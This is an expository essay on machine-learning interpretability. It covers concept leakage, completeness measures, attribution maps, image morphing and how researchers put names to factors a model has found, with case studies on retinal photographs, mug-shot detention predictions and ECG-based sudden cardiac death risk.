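More recent work has focused on measuring leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compare how much a concept's score and its true answer each reveal about the outcome. They use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the true answer to "was the applicant in a hurry?" removed 10% of the uncertainty about default and the model's hurry score removed 25%, the leakage for that concept would be the difference, 0.15.

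Checking how accurately a model predicts concepts can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on the same artificial data. Both predicted over 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the outcomes correctly. They then replaced each model's concept scores with the true concept values. One model predicted outcomes as accurately as those values allow, while the other fell 30 percentage points short because it had relied on other information in the scores.

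Researchers list an incomplete set of concepts among the main causes of leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something else. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a tumour biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list, so the model may learn to encode this in the score for grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses. The hidden factor in this example has a familiar name, but the leakage score would be the same if it had none, because it measures how much extra information gets through without identifying it.

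### Giving the unnamed part its own channel

In 2020, Koh and colleagues suggested another way to deal with incomplete concept lists. Developers can add a side channel that lets information from the input reach the prediction without passing through the named concepts. Unnamed factors can then affect the prediction without being encoded in the concept scores. However, the channel may also carry information about the named concepts, so correcting one of them may not have the intended effect.

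An unnamed channel doesn't reliably capture only the unnamed factor. Mahinpei and colleagues added one unnamed number to their bottleneck model that lacked a concept. Across repeated training runs, the number predicted the missing concept with an average AUC of 0.4, give or take 0.4. An AUC near 0 would mean that the number tracked the concept with the sign reversed, so the low average is slightly less bad than it looks. But the result varied from run to run, and the number sometimes also contained information about the two named concepts.

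*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) observes that models with a side channel often match the accuracy of ordinary networks whichever concepts they are given. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show whether they use the concepts, and in the extreme case they could ignore them completely. The paper proposes a "bottleneck mode" that predicts from the concepts alone, and a score based on this mode for how much the side channel reduces interpretability. The mode is useful for studying unnamed factors, because the difference between predictions made with and without the side channel shows how much of the prediction depends on them.

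Espinosa Zarlenga goes further and argues that some leakage is benign. With only 22 bird attributes, a strict bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. Adding 500 unnamed numbers raised this to 73.3%, and the model predicted the attributes almost as well as the strict one did. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga penalised the mistakes the model still made when every attribute had its true value, which taught it to respond to corrections. Without the penalty, a model with this many unnamed numbers hardly improved when someone corrected its attributes.

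To check that the model used the attributes sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species with those of the strict model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two separately trained strict models shared (4.5). Without the penalty, only 2.0 matched.

Whether this model is interpretable depends on what people want from it. Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can trace its output entirely to the named concepts, and a model with 500 unnamed numbers fails that test. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts doesn't fully explain the outcome either, and that a partial explanation with better predictions is preferable. This seems right if the named part behaves as people expect. But the comparison of the five largest weights shows only how the model uses its most important attributes.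 Hundreds of small weights can matter a great deal together, as they do in the lender's sum, and the extra 26 points of accuracy suggest that they do here. People know where in the model the unnamed information is and roughly how much it adds, but they still don't know what it is.

### How much a set of names recovers

Dell and Rambachan describe a measure of how much of a model's success a set of named factors can reproduce. It is called completeness, and economists first used it to compare their theories with machine learning. The formula is

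C = (named − baseline) / (full − baseline)

where "named" is the performance of a prediction from the named factors, "full" is that of a flexible model with access to everything in the data, and "baseline" is that of a simple prediction without either. A completeness of 0 means that the names add nothing to the baseline, and 1 means that they do as well as the full model.

In Mahinpei and colleagues' missing-concept experiment, guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the true values of the two concepts give 0.875, and the full model reaches 0.999. The two concepts therefore account for 0.375 of the model's 0.499 improvement over guessing, a completeness of 75%. Using the model's leaky scores for these concepts instead of the true values would make their completeness appear to be 100%.

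Substitution also inflates completeness. In the example of the 100 loan applicants, hurry accounts for 36% of the variation in the model's predictions (the square of their 0.6 correlation), even though the model doesn't use hurry. A concept with a correlation of 0.95 would account for about 90%. Completeness measures how well the named concepts predict the model's output, so a high value doesn't show that the model relies on them.

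A low completeness value can also mislead, because it doesn't indicate how many factors are missing. Yeh and colleagues, who use a similar measure, give an extreme example. A lamp has ten switches and is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Someone who knows the positions of only nine switches can only guess whether the lamp is on, so completeness is 0 even though just one factor is missing.

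Dell and Rambachan calculated completeness for the survey of inflation expectations. The original researchers, Andre, Haaland and colleagues, had people read every answer and code the causes that it mentioned, and this hand-coding serves as the full model. To get their twenty features, Dell and Rambachan used a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits a representation into many separate features) and kept those that best predicted people's expectations. A language model then compared answers in which a feature was strong with answers in which it was absent, and wrote a short description of the difference. Each set of predictors included the same ten background characteristics:

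| Predictors | R² on held-out answers | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Background characteristics only | 0.108 | 0% |
| With 20 named concepts | 0.147 | 51% |
| With the 20 unlabelled features behind them | 0.167 | 77% |
| With 479 hand-coded features | 0.184 | 100% |

For the named concepts, the calculation is (0.147 − 0.108) / (0.184 − 0.108) = 0.039 / 0.076, or about 51%. Replacing the features with descriptions reduced the gain over the baseline by about a third, from 0.059 to 0.039.

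Some of this loss may occur because a description leaves out part of what the feature responds to, and some because the language model misjudges which answers fit the description. If the model only decides yes or no, the difference between a strong and a weak case is also lost. The lecture doesn't separate these causes, but having two people apply the same descriptions independently could help separate them. If they often disagreed, careless or ambiguous labelling would explain part of the gap, and better instructions might recover that part.

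The 100% in the table represents what 479 hand-coded features can predict, which may be less than everything in the answers can predict. People had to recognise each feature to code it, so the benchmark also leaves out any factor that no coder recognised. Some of the twenty concepts predicted expectations without closely matching any hand-coded feature, such as blaming President Biden by a nickname or complaining about government "giveaways". These were missing from the hand-coded list, but they were easy to put into words once the procedure had found them.

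Names did much better in a study of child protection in Michigan. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions in Multistage Systems* (2026), Baron, Dobbie and colleagues, including Rambachan, examined the notes of investigators who decide whether to open a case against a family. They trained a model to predict the decision from the notes. Then they picked out families with a similar risk according to administrative records but very different scores from the notes, and a language model described how the notes differed. It produced five themes:

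- evidence that confirms harm or injury
- missing, unclear or contradictory evidence of abuse
- evidence that the child receives adequate care
- an absent caregiver or an unstable home
- a caregiver who involves the child in something dangerous or exploitative

On held-out cases, these five themes had a completeness of about 84%. If the full model had an AUC of 0.90, the themes would have an AUC of 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.4, or about 0.84.

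The 84% for case notes and the 51% for answers about inflation can't be compared directly, because they have different baselines. The child-protection study measured from chance, so its 84% includes anything the themes predict that ordinary records could also have predicted. The inflation study measured from ten background characteristics, so its 51% includes only what the named concepts add to them. If its baseline were guessing the average, with an R² of 0, the same twenty concepts and ten characteristics would together score 0.147 / 0.184, or 80%.

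How much familiar concepts explain probably also depends on the material. Investigators' notes record, in ordinary language, the evidence that they or their agency will use to decide, so much of what predicts the decision is already in words. Photographs contain no such written evidence, and in a study of mug shots that Dell and Rambachan also describe, named facial features explained only 27% of the variation in a model's predictions.

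## Showing a factor without naming it

Researchers who can't put a factor into words can still show it. They can mark the part of a picture that matters, collect pictures in which the factor is strong, or generate new pictures in which it is stronger.

People often convey a property by showing a sample of it. A customer who has no word for a shade of green can hand over a piece of cloth and ask for curtains to match. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this exemplification, in which a sample has a property and also refers to it. A tailor's swatch exemplifies its colour and weave but not its size, although it has all three. Catherine Elgin, who applied the idea to science, added that a good sample makes it easy to notice a property that is otherwise hard to pick out.

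Customers don't need a word for any of this, but they do need to know which property the swatch is a sample of, and they know that from being familiar with how tailors use swatches. No such custom exists for an unnamed factor. A face with a high score also has an age, an expression, a haircut and a light source, and the researcher can't tell viewers which of these to ignore.

### Maps of important regions

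An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, used such maps on a factor that nobody could name. They trained networks at Google on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of patients, although eye doctors can't tell a patient's sex from these photographs. The unnamed factor is whatever differs between the men's and women's photographs.

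Poplin and colleagues produced 100 maps for each outcome and asked three ophthalmologists, who didn't know what the maps were meant to explain, which structures they highlighted. The optic disc is the pale spot where the nerve leaves the eye, and "nonspecific" covers maps that highlighted the whole image evenly or just its border:

| Predicted outcome | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nonspecific |
|---|---|---|---|
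| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Body mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |

At least 49 of the 100 maps for sex must have highlighted both the disc and the vessels, since 78 and 71 total 149. The maps therefore don't narrow the factor to one structure, let alone one property of it. Men's discs might be larger, paler or rounder than women's, or have a sharper edge, and a map could look much the same in each case. For body mass index, the maps give hardly any information, perhaps because the signal is spread over the whole photograph.

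The maps also came from smaller, less accurate networks that Poplin and colleagues trained only for this purpose. The network with the AUC of 0.97 might rely on something else.

Viewers can easily read too much into a highlighted region. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people confidently drew opposite conclusions from identical maps. Carlson's circles soon led Biederman and Shiffrar to a rule for sexing chicks, but knowing where to look hasn't been enough with retinas. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the responsible features as elusive, even with heat maps and measurements.

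### From regions to measurements

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used maps only as a source of hypotheses. They trained a network to distinguish men from women in photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.73 on images from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on images from a public collection. Its maps mostly highlighted the optic disc and the vessels. The researchers then altered photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

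These impressions were still vague, so the researchers turned them into 14 differences that they could measure, such as a larger disc, a darker ring around it or more branches in the vessels. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine differed between men and women in the expected direction. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five held up. The table gives some of the differences in standard deviations:

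| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Area covered by vessels, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Without the second set of photographs, disc size would have looked like one of the clearest discoveries. All the differences in the table shrank, which is common when researchers pick the largest results from a small sample.

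The maps had highlighted the disc, but none of the three hypotheses about the disc itself (its size, brightness and edge) passed both tests. The network might use some other property of the disc, or the disc might matter only in contrast to the ring around it, which is darker in men.

The confirmed differences are also far too small to explain the best networks' success. With a gap of 0.27 standard deviations, a randomly chosen man's eye has more vessel branches than a randomly chosen woman's only about 58% of the time. Three of the five confirmed measurements are the number of branches, the number of branching points and total vessel length. These probably overlap heavily, so combining them would add little.

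A network trained on more photographs might reveal more. Delavari and colleagues trained theirs on 3,306, while Poplin and colleagues had almost 1.8 million, so the smaller set may have left the network unable to learn whatever the other one relied on. Another approach is to measure everything that eye doctors can think of. Delavari and colleagues mention a study by Yamashita and colleagues that compared about 40 such measurements and reached an accuracy of 77.9% by combining them. However, that study didn't correct for testing so many at once, and a network might not use the same measurements. This last problem also applies to some extent to the five confirmed differences. The ideas for them came from studying the network, but the tests compared men's eyes with women's, so they confirmed that the retinas differ without showing that the network uses those differences.

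Delavari and colleagues also tried to teach people the differences. They showed 26 ophthalmologists and 31 novices pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked which was the man's. Both groups scored about 52%, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, both scored about 66%. A network's AUC is its chance of ranking such a pair correctly, so the trained people did about as well as the network had on the public collection.

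Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having learned everything they could from the network. But the training included both a description of the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and no group practised without the description. People may have learned part of the skill just by seeing which answers were right, as chick sexers do.

### Groups of image patches

Ghorbani and colleagues developed a method called ACE, which collects examples of a concept without anyone choosing the concept first. It works on one class of images at a time, such as police vans:

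1. It cuts about 50 images of the class into patches at three scales, so that a patch may show a texture, part of an object or a whole object.
2. It enlarges each patch to the size of a normal image, runs it through the network and records the internal representation.
3. It groups patches with similar representations and discards those that don't fit well into any group.
4. It uses TCAV to test whether each group matters to the class.

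The output is a set of unlabeled groups of image patches. For basketball, the most important group showed players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training images the researchers checked, 48 contained a jersey.

Thirty people then tried to pick the odd one out of six patches. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for groups that people had labelled by hand, compared with 17% for guessing. But when they were asked to describe a group in one word, only 56% on average gave the most common answer or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". People can evidently see that some patches belong together without agreeing on what to call them, although the disagreement here was mild and the things shown all have names.

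ACE would probably be less helpful with retinas. It would collect a group of optic discs, which ophthalmologists would recognise, but the group wouldn't show how men's discs differ from women's. The method finds things that fit into a patch and recur in many images, so it can easily miss a slight difference in something that every image contains, or a factor that depends on how the parts are arranged.

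Arrangement matters more for some classes than others. Ghorbani and colleagues scattered patches from a class's four most important groups over a blank background. The network still classified more than 80% of these jumbled images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes they studied, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. For the rest, the network presumably needed the arrangement or something else that the four groups didn't contain.

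A researcher can also show people a prototype, a typical example such as the patch nearest the middle of a group. Prototypes show what a model's inputs usually look like, but they display weak factors poorly. In the 400 photographs that Delavari and colleagues used for their final test, men's eyes had an average of 351 vessel branches and women's had 335. Few people would notice that difference between two typical photographs, so extreme examples are more likely to help.

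### Synthetic images and what viewers learn from them

Even the most extreme photograph in a collection contains much that is unrelated to the factor. Feature visualisation is meant to avoid this by creating an image from scratch. The researcher picks a unit, one of the many numbers that a network computes internally, and usually starts with random noise. A program calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit's value, or activation, and then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it. It repeats this many times. Without further constraints the result looks like noise, so developers add rules that favour smoother and more natural images. It can then be hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the rules.

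*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well example images show people what activates part of a network. Participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images and 92% when they were ordinary photographs, which also led them to answer almost four seconds faster. Without any examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

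A second experiment repeated the comparison, and the gap was even wider, with 72% accuracy for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Specialists in neural networks did no better than other people. When people saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to show how a network behaves on natural images, which seems fair. A more important limitation is that they chose test images from the two extremes of activation to see how well people could do at best. Most images activate a unit moderately, and viewers would probably find those much harder to judge.

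Some parts of the network were difficult to understand because the images that activated them most strongly looked very different from each other or shared nothing that matched a human concept. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants still chose correctly, and couldn't explain how they did it. This is the result one would hope for with an unnamed factor, since participants apparently used a property that nobody could state. However, some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and others may have relied on a property that merely accompanies the one that activates that part of the network.

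*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) introduced a task that makes such shortcuts harder. Participants see two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and judge which cover changes the unit's activation less. Both copies show the same scene, so viewers need some idea of what in it matters, beyond recognising the right kind of photograph. The task still has to be set up carefully. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which used a similar task with 191 people, reports that covers often landed on the background and made the answer obvious.

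People can pass either test without knowing everything the unit responds to. A unit may respond to several unrelated things, while the synthetic image shows only one of them. It may also respond fairly strongly to something that never appears among its most extreme images. Some features may be imperceptible to people, and a reference image will then help only if it exaggerates them.

### Morphed pairs

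In their mug-shot study, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan wanted to see what made their model predict that a judge would jail a defendant before trial. They altered a picture of a face so that the model's score changed gradually while the face stayed realistic. Dell and Rambachan explain this technique, called morphing, in their lecture.

Let *x* be a picture and *r*(*x*) its score, here the predicted risk of detention. The gradient ∇*r*(*x*) lists how fast the score rises with each pixel. The simplest way to raise the score would be to follow the gradient directly:

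*x*′ = *x* + η∇*r*(*x*)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Dell and Rambachan show that the result no longer looks like a face. A small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 10,000 numbers, and almost every choice of them produces meaningless speckle. The gradient doesn't account for the way the numbers in a real face depend on each other. For example, if one part of a cheek gets lighter, the skin next to it usually does too.

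Suppose an image of a face has 10,000 pixels, and making any one of them a shade lighter changes the predicted risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, upwards for half of the pixels and downwards for the rest. Changing every pixel by one shade in the direction that raises the risk then adds 10 percentage points. A viewer would see at most a faint speckle, and larger changes would hide the face behind it.

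Morphing therefore needs a second model, a generator *g*, which turns a short list of numbers *z*, called a latent code, into a realistic picture *g*(*z*). The full procedure is:

1. Train the model that computes the score *r* from a picture.
2. Train the generator *g* on pictures alone, without telling it the outcomes.
3. Choose a starting code *z* and generate the face *g*(*z*).
4. Calculate how fast the score of the generated face, *r*(*g*(*z*)), rises with each number in the code.
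5. Change the code accordingly: *z*′ = *z* + η∇*r*(*g*(*z*)). The gradient now has one entry for each number in the code, not one for each pixel.
6. Generate the new face *g*(*z*′) and repeat steps 4 and 5 from there until the score has changed enough. The first and last faces form the morphed pair.

For example, let the code be (1.0, 0.4), and let the score rise by 0.2 for each unit increase in the first number and fall by 0.1 for each unit increase in the second. With η = 0.5, the new code is (1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2, 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1) = (1.1, 0.35), and the score goes up by about 0.025. If the generator is good, every code along the way produces a plausible face.

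One can check the technique by morphing along a familiar factor. When the score was a prediction of age, the faces aged. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used the same technique on heart traces. Their generator can also convert a real trace into its code, so they could start from an actual patient's trace. In both studies, people who looked at morphed pairs could describe some of the changes in words.

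Realistic results are possible in other fields too. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) altered retinal photographs to add or remove signs of diabetic eye disease. Four AI specialists and six ophthalmologists struggled to pick out the altered photograph from a set of three. But a realistic change can still alter several features at once. In one example, adding signs of disease enlarged existing lesions and created new ones, and a viewer can't tell from the two photographs which change mattered more to the score.

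### Why text is harder to morph

The same method should in principle work for text, with a language model as the generator, but Dell and Rambachan know of no clear example in which researchers have steered one along a trained predictor to discover a factor. They describe three obstacles. A direction in a text representation usually mixes several concepts, so moving along it changes many things at once. Sparse autoencoders separate the concepts better, but changing one of their features doesn't change the text cleanly. Asking a language model to rewrite a text so that it has more of the factor requires researchers to describe the factor, which is what they are trying to discover.

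Researchers can already steer generated text to change known attributes such as style or sentiment. To show an unnamed factor in text, however, they still have to compare real documents, as Baron and colleagues did with case notes in the child-protection study.

### How far contrasts narrow the possibilities

A single sample leaves viewers with a long list of properties that might be the factor. More samples shorten the list, but they rule out common properties less reliably than rare ones. If half of all people have a property that is unrelated to the score, nine high-scoring faces will all have it only about 0.2% of the time. If 90% of people have it, all nine will share it 39% of the time. Low-scoring faces help viewers rule out the common property, because most of them will have it too. This may be why participants in Borowski and colleagues' study tended to do better when they also saw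 images that activated the network weakly.

Comparing real people who score high and low on a factor can't show whether a difference between them is the factor itself or a property that usually accompanies it. If older defendants tend to score higher, high scorers will be older on average even if the model ignores age. A researcher can compare people of the same age, much as Baron and colleagues compared families with similar recorded risk, but this works only for properties that someone has recorded.

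Morphed pairs can do better because both faces start from the same code, so much of what distinguishes one real person from another stays the same. But they have a similar weakness, because the generator learns from real photographs which properties go together. If grey hair and wrinkles usually appear together, a step that raises the score may change both, even if the model responds to only one. The researcher can then try to change the hair alone and see whether the score changes. The model can score faces that don't exist, so this test is possible if the generator can separate the two properties.

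The score may also combine several factors, and following its gradient changes all of them at once. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore morphed a second time, in a direction that kept the first difference they had found unchanged. Each round can reveal something that an earlier one obscured, if people recognised the earlier difference well enough to measure it.

Finally, people have to be able to notice the contrast. If a generator can increase the extra length of an interval in a heart trace from 2 milliseconds to 40, the difference on paper grows to a millimetre, which a cardiologist could see. The lender's analyst could train a generator on her applicants' logs and produce a morphed pair, but she would get two columns of 340 slightly different numbers. She might learn more by replaying both versions as screen recordings, where she could see the pauses.

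## How people put a name to a factor a model has found

Morphed pairs and exemplars give people something to look at, but one viewer's impression isn't yet a name that others can use or check. Dell and Rambachan find the same four stages in many attempts to get from a model's score to a tested description:

1. Scoring: every case gets a number, such as the risk of jail that a model predicts from a mug shot.
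2. Contrasting: researchers collect cases with high and low scores, or generate morphed pairs.
3. Interpretation: people or a language model look at the contrast and say what differs.
4. Evaluation: researchers measure the named feature in fresh cases and check whether it goes along with the outcome.

Researchers could sort the mug shots for the first stage by either the model's predictions or the judge's decisions, but the predictions smooth out much of the noise in the decisions. A judge may jail one defendant and release a very similar one for reasons that have nothing to do with either face, and viewers comparing the two would look for a difference that isn't there. The model can also score faces that don't exist, which morphing requires.

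Naming a factor lets people ask questions that they couldn't ask with only a score. In the child-protection study, Baron and colleagues had five named themes from investigators' notes, so they could check which ones the best investigators recorded more often. These investigators were 10.1 percentage points more likely to record evidence that a child was well cared for. An agency could train other investigators to look for such evidence, but it would be hard to train them to look for an unnamed direction in a model's representation.

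### Checking that the name came from the pictures

People may see things in morphed pairs that have nothing to do with the model, just as they see animals in inkblots. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, call this the Rorschach test problem. For example, if the researchers who built a model look at its pictures and suggest that the high-scoring faces look angrier, they may have got this from the pictures or expected it beforehand.

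Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore paid strangers to interpret the pictures. If many of these people independently give the factor the same name, the name probably comes from the pictures. Ludwig and Mullainathan grant that a researcher's private inspiration can also be useful, but nobody else can repeat it.

Agreement on a name isn't enough, because strangers may share the same idea of what a criminal looks like. A separate group also has to rate real photographs for the named feature, and their ratings have to correlate with the model's score.

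A language model can interpret the examples instead of a person, and can produce thousands of suggestions cheaply. Dell and Rambachan expect people and language models to pick out different things in the same examples, but there has been little systematic comparison so far. A language model's training data may also have included the test data, in which case the test data aren't really fresh.

When many descriptions are tested, some pass by chance. Dell and Rambachan mention a procedure by Zhong and colleagues that generated 3,296 candidates, of which 13 survived a correction for multiple testing. At the usual 5% threshold, a useless description passes one time in twenty, so 3,296 useless descriptions would give about 165 apparent discoveries. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each candidate would need a result that chance would produce less than once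 in about 66,000 attempts. A threshold that strict also rejects some real features, so some of the other 3,283 candidates may have been right.

When researchers choose a feature for its test result, even a real one tends to look better than it is, as Delavari and colleagues' retinal measurements did in the first set of photographs. Suppose twenty features are each associated with a true difference of 3 percentage points in the outcome, and the test measures each difference with a typical error of 1 point. The feature with the largest measured difference will show almost 5 points on average, because its error happened to be large and positive. Statisticians can correct for this, or researchers can measure the chosen feature again on data they didn't use to choose it.

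Cases held back for testing can't be used to find the feature, so a small study may miss features that it could have found by using all its data. Reusing the data is difficult because a procedure may produce different names when it runs on a different part of the data. Dell and Rambachan list this as an open problem.

### Faces and jailing

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or get arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan used records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to train a network that predicts the decision from the mug shot alone. They claim only that a face helps to predict what the judge will do, not that it reveals what the defendant will do.

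The network had an AUC of 0.625. That is poor compared with image recognition, where 0.99 is common, but judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information. The mug shot accounted for between a quarter and almost half of the predictable variation. The actual jailing rate differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted risk of detention and the quarter with the lowest. It differed by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences.

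To check whether the network had simply rediscovered something familiar, Ludwig and Mullainathan collected the defendants' age, gender, race and skin colour, along with four impressions that psychologists had already linked to faces: dominance, trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. Together, these explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also showed people real mug shots and paid them for correctly guessing whom the judge had jailed. Guesses can draw on things that people notice but couldn't list. The guesses were only modestly better than chance, and the network's predictions remained highly informative after the researchers took them into account. This suggests that people weren't already using much of what the network had found, even in ways they couldn't put into words.

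Next, participants saw morphed pairs and guessed which face the network rated as more likely to lead to jail. At first they did about as well as others had done with real mug shots, slightly above 50%. After each guess they learned whether they were right, and they soon reached almost 70%. Someone can reach 70% by recognising the difference in only 40% of the pairs and guessing on the rest.

At the end, participants described what they had been looking for, and a sizeable share said the lower-risk faces looked tidy and clean, while the others looked unkempt or sloppy. Ludwig and Mullainathan called this feature "well-groomed". A separate group then rated mug shots for it, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

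They then generated new pairs that differed in predicted risk but not in grooming. This time participants consistently described a wider, rounder or puffier face, which became "heavy-faced". Judges were more likely to release defendants with either feature:

| Feature | Difference in jailing rate between top and bottom quarter | As a share of the overall jailing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 5.5 points | 24% |
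| Heavy-faced | 7 points | about 30% |

Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature, although they deal with such cases all the time.

However, the two newly named features left most of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained. When Ludwig and Mullainathan added them to the familiar features, the share they could explain rose from 22.3% to 27%. That increase seems small, given that the two new features explained far more of the predictions than race or skin colour did, but the new features probably overlap with the familiar ones. For example, if people find well-groomed faces more attractive, a rating of attractiveness already contains part of the effect of grooming.

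Some of the remaining 73% may come from features that already have names but were rated imprecisely. If two people disagree about how well-groomed a defendant looks, their average rating will only roughly match whatever the network responds to. More careful ratings might raise the 27% somewhat, but they are unlikely to close most of the gap, and Ludwig and Mullainathan think that many other features remain to be found.

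It is also unclear whether judges respond to grooming itself. In another experiment, participants played the judge and saw criminal records with mug shots randomly altered in either grooming or heavy-facedness. They were more likely to jail the less well-groomed and the less heavy-faced versions. Because the alterations were random, the faces' appearance must have influenced these participants, but they weren't judges and their decisions were hypothetical. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the result suggestive and leave the causal question to later work.

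### Heart traces and sudden death

In sudden cardiac arrest, the electrical signals that coordinate the heartbeat fail, and most people die within minutes unless they get help. An implanted defibrillator can shock the heart back into rhythm, but doctors find it hard to tell who needs one. They rely mostly on the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover a Hidden Electrical Signal in the Heart*, about two-thirds of the devices in patients considered high-risk never deliver a shock. Many other people die without ever having had their ejection fraction measured.

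Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and three colleagues looked for a better sign of sudden cardiac death risk in ordinary heart traces, or ECGs, and published their results in *Nature* in June 2026. They used a standard 64-layer network to predict these deaths from 441,614 traces, which came from one region of Sweden and were linked to death certificates. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the data was interesting but the network was not (*AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*).

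Obermeyer's team was unusually careful to keep some of that data unseen. He describes the plan in the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' comments and the team's replies. The team trained a first version of the model on 30% of the data, tested it on another 30% and left the rest untouched. If the paper progressed at the journal, they would retrain the model on the 60% already used, freeze it, and only then open the remaining 40%.

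The first version had an AUC of 0.837. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the published figure as 0.872, on 119,541 locked traces from 35,885 patients. The final model was trained on twice as much data, which may explain the improvement. But if the team had accidentally tuned the first version to its test data, the AUC would probably have fallen.

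The model flagged 2.2% of the Swedish sample as high-risk, and 7.0% of this group died suddenly within a year, compared with 4.6% of patients with a low ejection fraction. Most of the flagged patients (86.1%) had no record of a low ejection fraction, partly because most people in the sample had never had it measured. But the model also picked out a group whose ejection fraction was known to be normal, and 6.4% of them died suddenly within a year.

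The researchers also tested the model in two other countries:

| Data | What the model had to predict | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, locked traces | Sudden cardiac death | 0.872 |
| Large US health system | Two dangerous heart rhythms | 0.822 |
| Taiwanese hospital | Cardiac arrest caused by a faulty rhythm | 0.767 |

One referee objected that the patients in the US and Taiwan were too different from the Swedish ones. The US data covered dangerous heart rhythms rather than deaths, and the patients in Taiwan had all come to an emergency department. Obermeyer and colleagues added warnings about these differences but kept the results in the main text. They argued that no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect, and that some cardiologists trust detailed case reviews or recorded rhythms more than death certificates.

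The referees' questions also led to the finding that the model's ranking carried over to the American data better than its cut-off did. In the first version, the cut-off that flagged 1.8% of the Swedish traces flagged 22.6% of the American ones. Obermeyer and colleagues think this is because American patients are sicker and more varied.

### The slurred wave

To find out what the model was responding to, the researchers then took a low-risk patient's trace and morphed it until the model rated it as high-risk. They did this because an attribution map wouldn't have shown them what was unusual about a trace. Cardiologists already knew many of the resulting changes, such as a shift in the heart's axis (the overall direction of its electrical activity), but one was new.

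A standard ECG shows the heart from twelve angles, called leads. One of them, aVL, views it from the left shoulder. Each heartbeat produces a tall spike, the QRS complex, when the main chambers activate. In aVL the line normally rises to a peak (the R wave) and then drops into a sharp dip (the S wave). *ИИ научился предсказывать внезапную смерть* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes a high-risk shape in which the end of the R wave is smoothed out and takes the place of the dip. Cardiologists call this shape slurred.

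To measure the slurring, Obermeyer and colleagues used two simple features, the first and second differences of the QRS complex. A first difference is the change from one reading to the next, and a second difference is the change in those changes. For example, suppose a sharp wave has the readings 8, 2, −4 and 0, and a slurred one has 8, 5, 2 and 0:

| | First differences | Second differences |
|---|---|---|
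| Sharp wave | −6, −6, 4 | 0, 10 |
| Slurred wave | −3, −3, −2 | 0, 1 |

Ignoring signs, the slurred wave has smaller numbers in both columns. Anyone with an ECG can do this calculation, so other researchers can test the slurring on their own patients without the model. The team didn't release the model's weights, which disappointed one referee. Obermeyer explained that it wasn't clear how European privacy law would apply.

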